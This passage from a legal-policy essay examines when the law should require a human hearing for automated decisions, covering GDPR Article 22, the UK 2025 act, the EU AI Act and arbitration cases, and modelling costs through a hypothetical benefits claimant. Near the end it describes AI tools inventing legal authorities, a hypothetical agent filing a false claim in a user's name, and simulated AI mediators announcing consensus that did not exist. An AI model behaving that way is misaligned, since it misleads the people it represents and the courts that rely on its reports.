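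Article 22 lists the right to human intervention separately from the right to express a point of view, and does not expressly require the human to read what the person wrote. Under guidelines that Europe's data-protection authorities finalised in 2018, the reviewer should have the authority to change the decision and should assess all the relevant data, including anything the person has added. Such a review is a human hearing in writing. But the guidelines do not bind courts, and nobody is required to offer the person a conversation.

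In its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for organisations to avoid Article 22 by having a human approve whatever the machine recommends. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a low score from SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have had nobody to question, since the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA denied having decided anything.

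*SCHUFA* would help Joan if an official approved nearly every stop the program proposed. It is much less clear whether the ruling would help her if the official rejected one in ten, because the court did not define how strongly an official can rely on a program before the ruling applies.

In a 2025 case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the court added that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how an automated decision used their data. The claimant had been unable to get a €10-a-month mobile phone contract. Such an explanation can help people see what to contest, but it does not give them a person who will hear their objections.

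Article 22 may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording it as part of the digital omnibus, a package of amendments to simplify the EU's digital laws. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that the new wording would move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that an early draft by the member states' governments appeared to drop this change. The governments agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), so the original Article 22 remains in force.

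### Britain lets the machine decide first

Britain had a nearly identical rule until 5 February 2026, when the relevant part of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* fully took effect. Erskine-Fox describes the change in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Most organisations may now let a machine make important decisions alone, as long as they tell people about the decisions and allow them to put their case, have a human intervene and contest the result.

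Stricter rules apply to especially sensitive data, such as health information. A solely automated decision based on a disabled claimant's medical records would require either the claimant's explicit consent or a legal or contractual basis backed by a substantial public interest. Joan's case involves only her wages, so the new law would generally allow a program to stop her payment, provided she could then challenge the decision.

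Like the GDPR, the British law lists representations and human intervention as separate safeguards. Joan could type her explanation into a form that a program reads, then ask for an official, who might look only at the two printouts. A court might well find this inadequate, since human intervention is of little use if the human ignores what the person has said, but the law does not expressly rule it out. Ministers could fix this without a new act of Parliament, because they can make regulations that add safeguards or define what counts as meaningful human involvement.

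The law requires much less of the police, other law-enforcement bodies and the intelligence services. Law-enforcement bodies may withhold the safeguards for certain reasons, such as to avoid obstructing an investigation, if a human meaningfully reconsiders the decision as soon as practicable. The person affected may never learn that this happened. For the intelligence services, a decision counts as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an "opportunity" to accept, reject or influence it. A decision would therefore apparently not count as entirely automated if an officer could have stepped in but never looked at the case.

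### Oversight and explanation under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates the design and use of AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits, and systems that help judges apply the law to the facts. The Act's preamble states that AI may support judges but that the final decision must remain "a human-driven activity".

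Humans must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively. The people assigned to this need the training and authority to understand the system's limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, and disregard its output or stop it. The overseer supervises the system but does not have to read anything Joan has written.

The act also gives rights to the people affected. An organisation must tell them when it uses a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them. If a decision has serious effects, they can ask for a clear explanation of its main elements and the system's part in it. So Joan could learn that a payment in March caused the trouble, but the AI Act itself would not require anyone to consider her reply.

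These duties have also been postponed. A separate part of the digital omnibus is already law and amended the AI Act from 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those that control access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The right to an explanation is in a different chapter of the act, but it applies only to high-risk systems, so it is doubtful whether people can use it before those dates.

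Even in 2028, the AI Act will probably not help Joan, because its definition of AI excludes programs that only carry out rules written by humans, and the program that stopped her payment compares two numbers. Robodebt's averaging would probably fall outside the act for the same reason. But Article 22 of the GDPR covers any automated processing of personal data, however simple.

### An award built on cases that did not exist

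An older rule bars judges and arbitrators from handing their power to decide to someone else. A Quebec court applied this rule to AI in April 2026, in what Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* calls the first publicly reported case of its kind.

The Quebec Superior Court's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec* (2026) concerned a Montreal care home that claimed about C$1.2 million from the public health authority. The contract allowed 90 days to give notice of a dispute, but the home's association took nearly three years. An arbitrator heard both sides for half a day and dismissed the claim as too late. But the only legal authorities behind the arbitrator's own reasoning were an article that nobody could find, and three court decisions and an arbitration award that did not exist.

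The care home and its association first complained that they had not been heard, but withdrew the complaint in court. They had, after all, spoken to the arbitrator for half a day. The judge still linked delegation to the right to be heard, using the maxim "he who decides must hear". A party is heard only if the person who decides the case listens to them. So if a machine made the decision, speaking to the arbitrator for half a day did not mean the parties had been heard.

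The judge also said that the parties had chosen this arbitrator from a list of ten and were entitled to that person's decision. The judge added that writing out the reasons improves a decision, because people who try to justify a first impression often discover that it was wrong. An arbitrator who leaves the writing to a machine misses this chance to notice a mistake.

It is less clear that a machine decided the case. According to Mayer Brown, the arbitrator told a trade publication that he had written the award himself, then asked a legal AI tool to add supporting authorities and trusted them without checking. If that is true, a human listened and decided, and the tool only added false references. The judge inferred from those references that the arbitrator had delegated his authority, but they show only that nobody checked them and don't establish who reached the conclusion.

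This objection does not undermine the judge's other main finding, that the arbitrator's failure to look up the cases probably affected the result, since he might have changed his mind if he had. The result was not necessarily wrong, though. The judge noted that Quebec's Court of Appeal had upheld a similar notice clause, so the new arbitrator may well dismiss the claim again.

The ruling does not forbid arbitrators from using AI. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* stresses that an award may stand if the arbitrator has checked the references, or if false references are only a minor part of it. Some of the judge's worries fit older programs better than current ones. He wrote that software follows programmed logic to a predetermined result, which describes Joan's data match but not a language model.

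### Who wrote the first draft?

Human assistants raised the same question long before AI. Milo (2026), in *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude*, recalls drafting an arbitration award in South Africa in 1999 as a trainee lawyer. The arbitrator first explained his view of the dispute and how the award should read, then heavily revised the draft. The losing side learned of the trainee's role from the bill and challenged the award in court. South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal upheld it because the parties had agreed to the assistant's role and the arbitrator had exercised his own judgment.

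The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator reverses this order by producing a draft before the human arbitrator has formed a view. The parties' consent makes this easier to defend, as Milo argues, but it is harder to identify the arbitrator's own judgment if he or she changes nothing in the draft. Consent might not be enough everywhere, since Mayer Brown notes that only a natural person may serve as an arbitrator in France.

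The High Court of South Africa faced a related problem in *FJL v TGO* (2026), a dispute between divorced parents over school fees. The father wanted to move two children to a cheaper school, and an acting judge ordered that they stay where they were while he tried to appeal. The acting judge's reasons contained about a dozen errors, including wrong references, quotations that combined text from different cases, and a nonexistent case called *Lubbe v Volkswagon SA*.

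All three appeal judges upheld the order in July 2026, and two of them declined to discuss AI. Justice Opperman wrote separately that "judicial authority must remain human, accountable and transparent". Opperman thought AI was the most plausible explanation for the *Lubbe* case but made no finding that anyone had used it, because the acting judge had not yet had a chance to answer. If the evidence had shown that a machine was the real decision-maker, Opperman would have held that this violated the father's constitutional right to a fair public hearing. These remarks do not bind other courts because they were not needed to decide the appeal.

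The father exposed the errors but did not win, because Opperman reconsidered the dispute under real law and reached the same result. India's Supreme Court was stricter in a ruling that month, which Opperman quotes. It held that a decision relying on precedents invented by AI is "no decision in the eyes of the law", even if they did not affect the outcome. The Indian rule is a stronger deterrent, but it could force a parent with a good case to start again because a judge was careless.

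In all these cases, invented references revealed the problem. As models invent fewer references, courts will find it harder to tell whether a person or a model made the decision.

In December 2022, China's Supreme People's Court instructed courts that AI may assist judges but must never decide cases in their place, however far the technology advances. Judges may use its output only for reference and remain responsible for their decisions. Users may refuse its help or stop using it at any time. The rule does not regulate how judges listen to the parties. A judge could read only a machine's summary of the parties' arguments, write the judgment alone, and still comply.

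### A human somewhere in the process

These rules require very different things of the human.

| Rule | What the person affected gets | What the human must do |
|---|---|---|
| *Goldberg* | A spoken hearing before welfare stops | Listen, decide and give reasons |
| *Mathews* | Whatever the three factors justify, often writing first and speech later | Hear the case at some stage |
| *Osborn* | A spoken hearing where fairness requires it | Listen to anyone with something relevant to say |
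| Article 6 of the Convention | An independent tribunal, sometimes on paper | Consider the case, and listen if facts or personal circumstances require it |
| GDPR, Article 22 | In many cases, a chance to give their view and contest the decision | Intervene, and read what the person wrote if the guidelines are followed |
| UK act of 2025 | Usually a chance to make representations and contest the decision | Intervene on request |
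| EU AI Act | Notice and an explanation | Oversee the system |
| *ARIHQ* and China's rule | A human decision-maker | Make the decision personally |

Only the first four rules, which are also the oldest, can give Joan someone to talk to, and under three of them a court or agency decides whether her case needs a conversation. The GDPR and the British act can get her case read by a person. The EU's rule that qualified staff must supervise platforms' decisions on complaints does not guarantee that a person will read it.

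The data-protection rules can also, perversely, give a person fewer rights when an official reviews the program's decision. Suppose Joan lives in Britain and a program stops her payment by itself. The office must then let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Now suppose the office adds an official who spends ten minutes comparing the two printouts before approving each stop. That is meaningful human involvement, so the decision is no longer solely automated and Joan loses the act's safeguards, though she may still have a right to appeal under benefits law. *SCHUFA* limits this effect in the EU when the official mostly follows the program, but not when the official thinks carefully about an incomplete file.

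An office that wants to avoid dealing with claimants therefore has a reason to hire a reviewer who never speaks to them.

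## Where should the law require a human hearing?

Judges, legislators and scholars have suggested other rules for decisions like Joan's, and five of them would treat her very differently.

| Rule | What would happen to Joan |
|---|---|
| A human hearing before every serious decision | An official asks her about the $1,400 before any payment stops |
| A human hearing on request | The program stops her payment, and an official hears her if she asks |
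| Proven accuracy and no right to a human | The program decides, and the office must show that it rarely makes mistakes |
| Informed consent | The program decides only if she and the office both agree |
| A ban in listed fields | The program may not decide, if benefits are on the list |

### Hearing everyone, or everyone who asks

*Goldberg* gave American welfare recipients the right to a hearing before their payments stopped. Some lawyers want similar protection wherever a machine might judge someone. The Council of Bars and Law Societies of Europe called in 2021 for a right to a human judge "at all stages of the proceedings". Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN's special rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, wrote in 2025 that the right to an independent tribunal "requires access to a human judge". Farooqui cites both in *Prawo do bycia sądzonym przez człowieka* (2026) and proposes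 writing the right into treaties, constitutions and statutes.

A hearing before the decision protects people who don't understand their letter or don't know they can appeal. The main objection is the cost of having officials hear everyone, including the many people the program had treated correctly. The wording of the right also matters. Under Farooqui's version, human judges would either make final decisions or "superintend" them, and a judge could superintend a program without reading anything Joan wrote.

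If people get a hearing only when they ask for one, officials can save their time for those who have something to say. Britain's 2025 act takes roughly this approach. Sir Geoffrey Vos, who has lectured on AI as Master of the Rolls, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, does the same for government decisions. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*, Vos (2026) accepts that a government may use AI to set someone's pension, but argues that a final judicial decision is different because it is the person's last chance to challenge the government. On this view, a program could stop Joan's payment, but a human judge would have to hear her last appeal. By August 2026, however, in *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary*, Vos was treating whether every case should keep a final appeal to a human as an open question.

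The weakness of this rule is that it helps only people who ask.

### Trusting an accurate machine

Aziz Huq's argument for a right to a well-calibrated decision suggests a law that makes the agency prove its program's accuracy and gives Joan no right to a human. Some French academics have suggested a field where a machine might do well. A 2026 report from Le Club des Juristes, which Vos quotes, recommends considering algorithms for cases about compensation, such as personal injury. Fixing damages is largely mechanical once a machine can compare every recent award. (The academics did not propose taking away the right to a human judge.)

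If a program makes fewer mistakes than officials, requiring officials to decide means that more people lose money they are owed. But it is hard to prove that a program is accurate. Experts who checked its decisions against the files would miss mistakes like the one in Joan's case, so the office would have to talk to the people concerned. Interviewing a random 1,000 of them would estimate a 10 percent error rate to within about 2 percentage points. So even if the law gave no one a right to a human hearing, the office would still need to hold some to show that the program is accurate.

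### Asking both sides

Vos proposes that machines should make court decisions only with the parties' "fully informed consent", and only after legislation allows it. Vos doubts that an AI could ever be the "independent and impartial tribunal" that Article 6 of the European Convention guarantees, but expects many people to choose a machine that decides in minutes, at little or no cost, over a human judge who takes months or years. Requiring consent would let those people choose the machine without forcing it on anyone else.

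The American Arbitration Association already works this way. If either side refuses the AI arbitrator, the dispute follows the association's ordinary procedure, as Georgetown Law's *AI Arbitration* explains. This gives each side a veto, which some will use for bad reasons. A building owner who owes a roofer $40,000 may prefer the ordinary procedure because it is slower. The veto might help explain two conflicting accounts of the service's popularity. Daily Journal's *Will AI create a K-shaped future for ADR* reports minimal adoption, while *SB 574* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes a news report that requests have flooded in. Both could be true if one side often requests the AI arbitrator and the other refuses.

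Consent is also easy to obtain from people who have little choice. The association expects its tool to expand into consumer and employment law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026). Employees often agree to arbitration in a contract they sign on their first day, long before they have a dispute. For consent to mean much, people should give it after the dispute arises, know how the machine works and how often it errs, and have an affordable human procedure available if they refuse.

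In Joan's case the office would always consent, since it chose the program. She could refuse, but if a human decision took four months and her rent was due on Friday, she would probably consent too.

### Keeping machines out

In September 2026 California's governor signed two laws that restrict the use of AI in decisions. The No Robo Bosses Act prohibits employers from relying only on AI to discipline or dismiss a worker (Governor of California, *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger*, 2026). The other law bars arbitrators from delegating any part of their decision-making to generative AI from 1 January 2027 (Carolino, *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys’ generative AI use*, 2026). In Britain, Lord Sumption, a retired Supreme Court justice, accepts AI as a tool for managing and summarising material but not for judging (Scottish Legal News, *Lord Sumption warns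 AI should never replace human judges*). The judges of England and Wales took the same position in October 2026, committing to use AI "to support but not replace judicial decision-making" (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*).

A ban on deciding by machine protects people who are in no position to refuse an automated decision, without requiring them to fill in a form, but it doesn't give them a right to be heard. The employment law requires an employer that relies mainly on a program to have a human "corroborate" its output and to notify the worker when announcing the decision, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*. Their account mentions no requirement that the human ask the worker what happened. This invites human-washing, in which a token human check makes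 an automated decision look like a human one. A manager could corroborate a record of six late arrivals without learning that the worker's bus route had closed.

Bans also prevent choices that harm nobody. Two building firms may be happy for a program to draft the award in a $20,000 dispute. The American Arbitration Association opposed the arbitration law, and Daily Journal's *AI in ADR* predicted that the bill would make the association's AI arbitrator "virtually unusable" in California. How far the law reaches depends on whether drafting an award for a human to revise counts as part of deciding. Federal law may also override it. States generally can't interfere with the fundamental features of arbitration, according to David Horton, a law professor quoted by Bloomberg Government.

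Enforcement is difficult too. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a claimant accused an arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide the dispute. A federal court dismissed the case in December 2025 without settling the matter, partly because the sum at stake was below the $75,000 needed to bring it there. People can hardly object to a judge's use of AI if they don't know about it. California legislators considered making judges disclose any reliance on generative AI but, according to the committee's analysis, agreed to replace this with a regular review of the judges' guidelines.

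### A hundred thousand stopped payments

Some invented numbers show how the *Mathews* factors (loss, risk of error and cost) might work for Joan's benefits office. Suppose that:

- the program stops 100,000 payments of $800 a month, and 10 percent of these stops are wrong
- a wrong stop that nobody corrects costs the person six months' benefit, or $4,800
- a hearing takes two hours of an official's time, including preparation, and costs $100
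- hearings correct 80 percent of the mistakes that come before them and never reverse a correct stop

| Arrangement | Hearings | Cost of hearings | Mistakes prevented or corrected | Mistakes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone heard first | 100,000 | $10 million | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| On request, 40% ask | 40,000 | $4 million | 3,200 | 6,800 |
| On request, 5% ask | 5,000 | $500,000 | 400 | 9,600 |
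| No hearings | 0 | $0 | 0 | 10,000 |
| No hearings, but a program that is wrong 2% of the time | 0 | $0 | 0 | 2,000 |

Each hearing costs $100 and has an 8 percent chance of saving someone $4,800, so it is worth $384 on average. By this calculation, hearings are worthwhile unless the program's error rate falls below about 2.6 percent. The last row shows why some people would rather improve the program. Cutting its error rate from 10 to 2 percent leaves as few mistakes as giving everyone a hearing, although the better program would also cost money.

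If 40 percent of people refused the machine, a consent rule would give similar results to hearings on request, except that the hearings would come before payments stopped. The effect of a ban depends on what replaces the machine. If officials decided from the same printouts, they would make many of the same mistakes.

Delay affects the total cost more than the officials' wages do. If the office hears everyone first, it has to keep paying them while they wait. Each month, it would pay $72 million to the 90,000 people who are not entitled to it, seven times the cost of the hearings. Justice Black worried about this in *Goldberg*. If the office can't recover any of that money, hearing everyone first is worthwhile only if the hearings take place within about 12 days, or about 24 days if it recovers half. The hearings would occupy around 115 full-time officials, and the office would need enough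 of them to keep waits short.

If hearings come afterwards, claimants bear the delay instead. With a three-month wait, each claimant who wins goes without $2,400 until it is repaid, and repayment does not restore a flat lost in the meantime.

### When few people ask

When only 5 percent of people ask for a hearing, hearings correct just 400 mistakes. The office could prevent as many by lowering the program's error rate from 10 to 9.6 percent. Each correction costs $1,250, the same as when everyone has a hearing, so low demand reduces total spending without making the system more efficient.

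Hearings are better value if people with good cases are more likely to ask for them. Suppose the office's program wrongly stops only 1,000 of the 100,000 payments. Hearing everyone would then cost $12,500 per mistake prevented, far more than the $4,800 saved by preventing each one. But if half of the people wrongly cut off ask for a hearing, and only 2 percent of the others do, the office holds 2,480 hearings and corrects 400 mistakes at $620 each. So hearings on request can be worth their cost even when the program is right 99 percent of the time, because their value depends on how often it is wrong about the people who ask.

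Whether people ask for a hearing depends on more than the strength of their case. Suppose that in the earlier program with 10,000 mistakes, half of the people affected have a friend or adviser who can explain the letter. If 60 percent of this group ask for a hearing and only 20 percent of the others do, the overall rate is 40 percent, as in the table. The published rate would not show that hearings correct 2,400 mistakes for people with help and 800 for people without.

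An agency can reduce the gap by contacting people first. It could phone them before stopping their payments and keep trying those who don't answer. It could also let people choose a time, which helped food-assistance applicants in Los Angeles. It should publish take-up rates for different groups, such as people with disabilities or those who don't speak the official language well.

### What the sum leaves out

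The sum counts a hearing as worthless unless it changes the result. Of the 100,000 people the office hears first, 92,000 lose their payment anyway, and the sum leaves out everything they gain from explaining themselves and getting an answer. This omission is serious if the relational view is right.

If the program is wrong 1 percent of the time, a hearing for everyone saves an average of $38 per person and costs $100, so being heard would have to be worth another $62 to each person to justify the hearing. That seems a small amount for someone who has just lost their rent money. But the $10 million spent on hearings could also pay about 1,040 people's benefits for a year, and some claimants would prefer that.

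Avery's experiment with students suggested that a right can also be valuable to people who don't use it. If the same is true of claimants, a right to a hearing on request benefits all 100,000 people, while the office pays only for the hearings they request. This is a good reason to prefer hearings on request when the program is accurate. But claimants benefit only if they know about the right and could realistically use it.

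The sum also leaves out the effect of hearings on other cases. A few dozen complaints like Joan's could lead the office to add a question about the date of the work, which could prevent thousands of mistakes. They would not have this effect if the office corrected only the cases in front of it, as the Australian department did.

### Paying for a human with time

If human hearings are slow and expensive and machine hearings are quick and free, people with savings will be able to wait for a human and people without savings will not, even though both have the same legal rights. The Californian committee quotes Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, which said in relation to personal data that people in a lawsuit are already under some coercion because of their circumstances, so their consent may not mean much. This applies equally to consent to a machine hearing.

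Court backlogs may grow. Vos notes that people are bringing more cases now that language models can help them, which widens access to justice but gives courts more to read. Local Government Lawyer reports that Vos thinks courts will have to use AI to cope with the increase. Vos also warns that the pressure to let machines decide cases is greatest where backlogs are longest, whether or not the cases are suitable for automated decisions.

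AI can save time without removing the human, though. The American Arbitration Association estimates that its AI arbitrator shortens a case from 60–75 days to 30–45, according to Bloomberg Government. Faegre Drinker's *Use of AI in Arbitral Institutions* (2026) gives smaller time savings from the association's early tests, in which the process was 20 to 25 percent faster and at least 35 percent cheaper. A benefits office could similarly have a program assemble the file and suggest questions, so that the official spends the two hours talking to Joan and phoning her old employer.

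But saved time helps claimants only if the office lets officials use it for hearings. Vos expects that pressures of time and money will lead a judge who must approve 1,000 machine decisions to accept the machine's recommendations.

A law could set a maximum wait for a human hearing and make it free for those who can't afford it, so that people don't have to spend their savings to get one. It could also base the right to a hearing on what the loss would mean to the person, not only on the sum in dispute.

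### Which decisions need a human?

No single rule suits every kind of decision, but seven features help determine when the law should require a human hearing. A hearing matters more when the loss is severe, when the loss can't be undone, when the decision depends on whether to believe someone, when it requires a moral judgement about that person, and when one side is much more powerful than the other. It matters less when both sides can freely agree to do without it. The seventh feature is the number of cases. A large number doesn't weaken anyone's claim to be heard, but it does make long hearings for everyone impractical.

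| | Stopped benefits | Removed posts | Small claims | Commercial arbitration | Criminal sentencing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | High | Usually low | Varies with income | Mostly money | Very high |
| Can anyone undo it? | Partly | Usually, but often too late | Usually | Rarely | No |
| Disputed credibility | Sometimes | Rarely | Often | Sometimes | Often |
| Moral judgement | Mainly in fraud cases | Sometimes | Rarely | Rarely | Always |
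| Unequal power | Extreme | Extreme | Varies | Often small | Extreme |
| Real consent | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible | Likely | Doubtful |
| Volume | High | Enormous | High | Low | Moderate |

For **stopped benefits**, the best rule is probably a short conversation with an official before the payment stops, followed by a full hearing for anyone who still disagrees. The cost is justified if the office acts within days, because the loss is severe and the claimant lacks alternatives. The automated system should be free to restart a payment by itself, since nobody needs a hearing to receive money they are owed. An accusation of fraud should always require a human hearing first, because it depends on what the person knew and intended.

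For removed posts, a machine can decide first and a human can hear people who have complained once and lost. People who lose a whole account deserve a human hearing sooner, especially if they earn a living from it. There is little point in a hearing before every removal, since most people whose posts are removed don't complain.

**Small claims** are harder because the two sides may want different things. Vos says eBay decides 60 million disputes a year, reportedly 90 percent of them without human intervention, and thinks people will probably come to accept machines for small disputes at first instance. Using a machine is reasonable when both sides agree to it after the dispute has begun. But anyone who is sued should be able to insist on a human, and a human should try to reach them before a court orders them to pay by default. If the case depends on whose account of a conversation is true,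 a human should hear both sides unless they have agreed otherwise. People are poor at spotting lies, so the main benefit of such a hearing is that someone can ask questions and check the answers.

In **commercial arbitration**, informed consent should usually be enough to waive a human hearing. Two companies with lawyers can judge the risks, and if they choose badly they mostly lose money. They should choose carefully, because American courts have very limited power to overturn an award and generally can't examine the arbitrator's reasoning. According to Vos, an international forum of commercial courts is drafting principles on what machines may do in such cases. A dispute between a company and its employee should fall under a different rule, even if the contract calls it arbitration.

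In **criminal sentencing**, a human should always hear the offender before deciding. The court is judging a person's character and conduct on behalf of the community, so the arguments from answerability and mercy are strongest here. In a 2025 speech, *What a Difference a Year Makes* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2025), Vos asked whether an offender should be able to choose a machine instead. There are good reasons not to allow this. Someone who has spent five months in jail awaiting sentence might choose the machine just to get a release date. Offenders would also pick whichever judge they expected to be more lenient. The sentence also matters to the victim, who may want a human to hear a statement about the crime and has not agreed to the use of a machine.

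This means accepting that some sentences will be less consistent than if a machine had decided them. To reduce the inconsistency, a judge could form a view first, then compare it with a program's recommendation and be required to explain any large difference.

### When nobody human speaks or listens

These rules mostly concern the listener and assume that a person is speaking, which is becoming less certain. Vos says that every litigant now takes their problem to a chatbot before considering a lawyer, and that colleagues find the arguments of people without lawyers generally better than before. Judges are also struggling with how much AI lets these people write. *Birss eyes page limit for litigants in person to state their case* (Rose, 2026) reports that Colin Birss, the incoming Master of the Rolls, has suggested a strict page limit.

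Joan might type two sentences about her overtime and have her chatbot turn them into ten pages of argument, which the office's program then summarises in a paragraph for an official. No human would have read Joan's own words, even though her two sentences would have served her better.

An AI agent, a program that acts for someone without needing instructions at each step, could remove Joan from the process. Suppose the agent can read her email. When the office's letter arrives, the agent finds her old employer's message about the late overtime and sends it to the office's program, which restarts the payment within a minute. Joan may never know there was a dispute. It is hard to argue that she has lost anything important, since most people would care more about getting their rent money than about discussing it with someone.

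Now suppose the agent doesn't find the message and submits a claim, wrongly, that the $1,400 was a gift. The office's program rejects the claim, and Joan learns that the dispute over her income was handled entirely by two programs and that her agent lost. She is worse off than if the agent had submitted nothing, because the office now has a false statement in her name. A human lawyer can make the same mistake, but a decent one would have asked her about the money first.

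Some companies already offer to settle disputes between agents. ArbitrateX's *First AI-native billing arbitration for agents* advertises binding AI rulings in under 60 seconds and gives the example of a complaint about the quality of a $12.50 purchase. A human hearing would be absurd for that amount. But an agent that makes 2,000 such purchases could lose a small business $25,000 before its owner noticed, and no single ruling would be large enough to attract a human's attention. A sensible rule would let the owner ask for a human hearing based on the total amount at stake in related disputes.

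Arbitral bodies have so far concentrated on who is responsible for an agent. The American Arbitration Association's *The Missing Layer in AI-Driven Commerce* (2026) notes that existing systems assume human participation, and introduces a paper by the association's president, Bridget McCormack, and David Fischer, who runs a technology company. McCormack and Fischer want a way to establish who is behind an agent's action, whom the agent is acting for, what the parties agreed and how much authority the agent had. This would help show whether the agent was entitled to say that the $1,400 was a gift, but it would not give Joan a chance to correct that statement.

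Researchers have used language models to simulate whole legal proceedings. In *Investigating Multi-Agent Deliberation in Law* (2026), one model writes the plaintiff's argument, another writes the defendant's, the plaintiff's model replies, and a third model decides the case. The researchers instruct the judge model to treat the arguments as "supplemental reasoning, not as new facts". That makes sense in a test of legal reasoning, where the facts are fixed. In a real benefits office, the same instruction would exclude Joan's whole case, which is a new fact. *LLM Agents in Law* (2026), a survey of such systems, also describes simulated mediations in which the AI participants showed "surface consensus". Agents that did this in a real dispute might announce a settlement while the people they represented disagreed as much as before.

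Inequality could also return in a new form. In Suttle and Lillis's experiment, when two language models argued before a third, the stronger one usually won, so a claimant with a free AI agent may be at a disadvantage against an agency with an expensive one.

A law announced by the Governor of California makes clear that public comments at local government meetings must come from real people and not AI bots. A similar rule for benefit hearings would be too harsh, since it would take AI agents away from people who write badly, speak another language or are too ill to argue. It would be better to let the agent speak and require the office to contact the person before an unfavourable decision becomes final. An official could show Joan what the agent had said about the $1,400, ask whether it was true, and let her answer in her own words.
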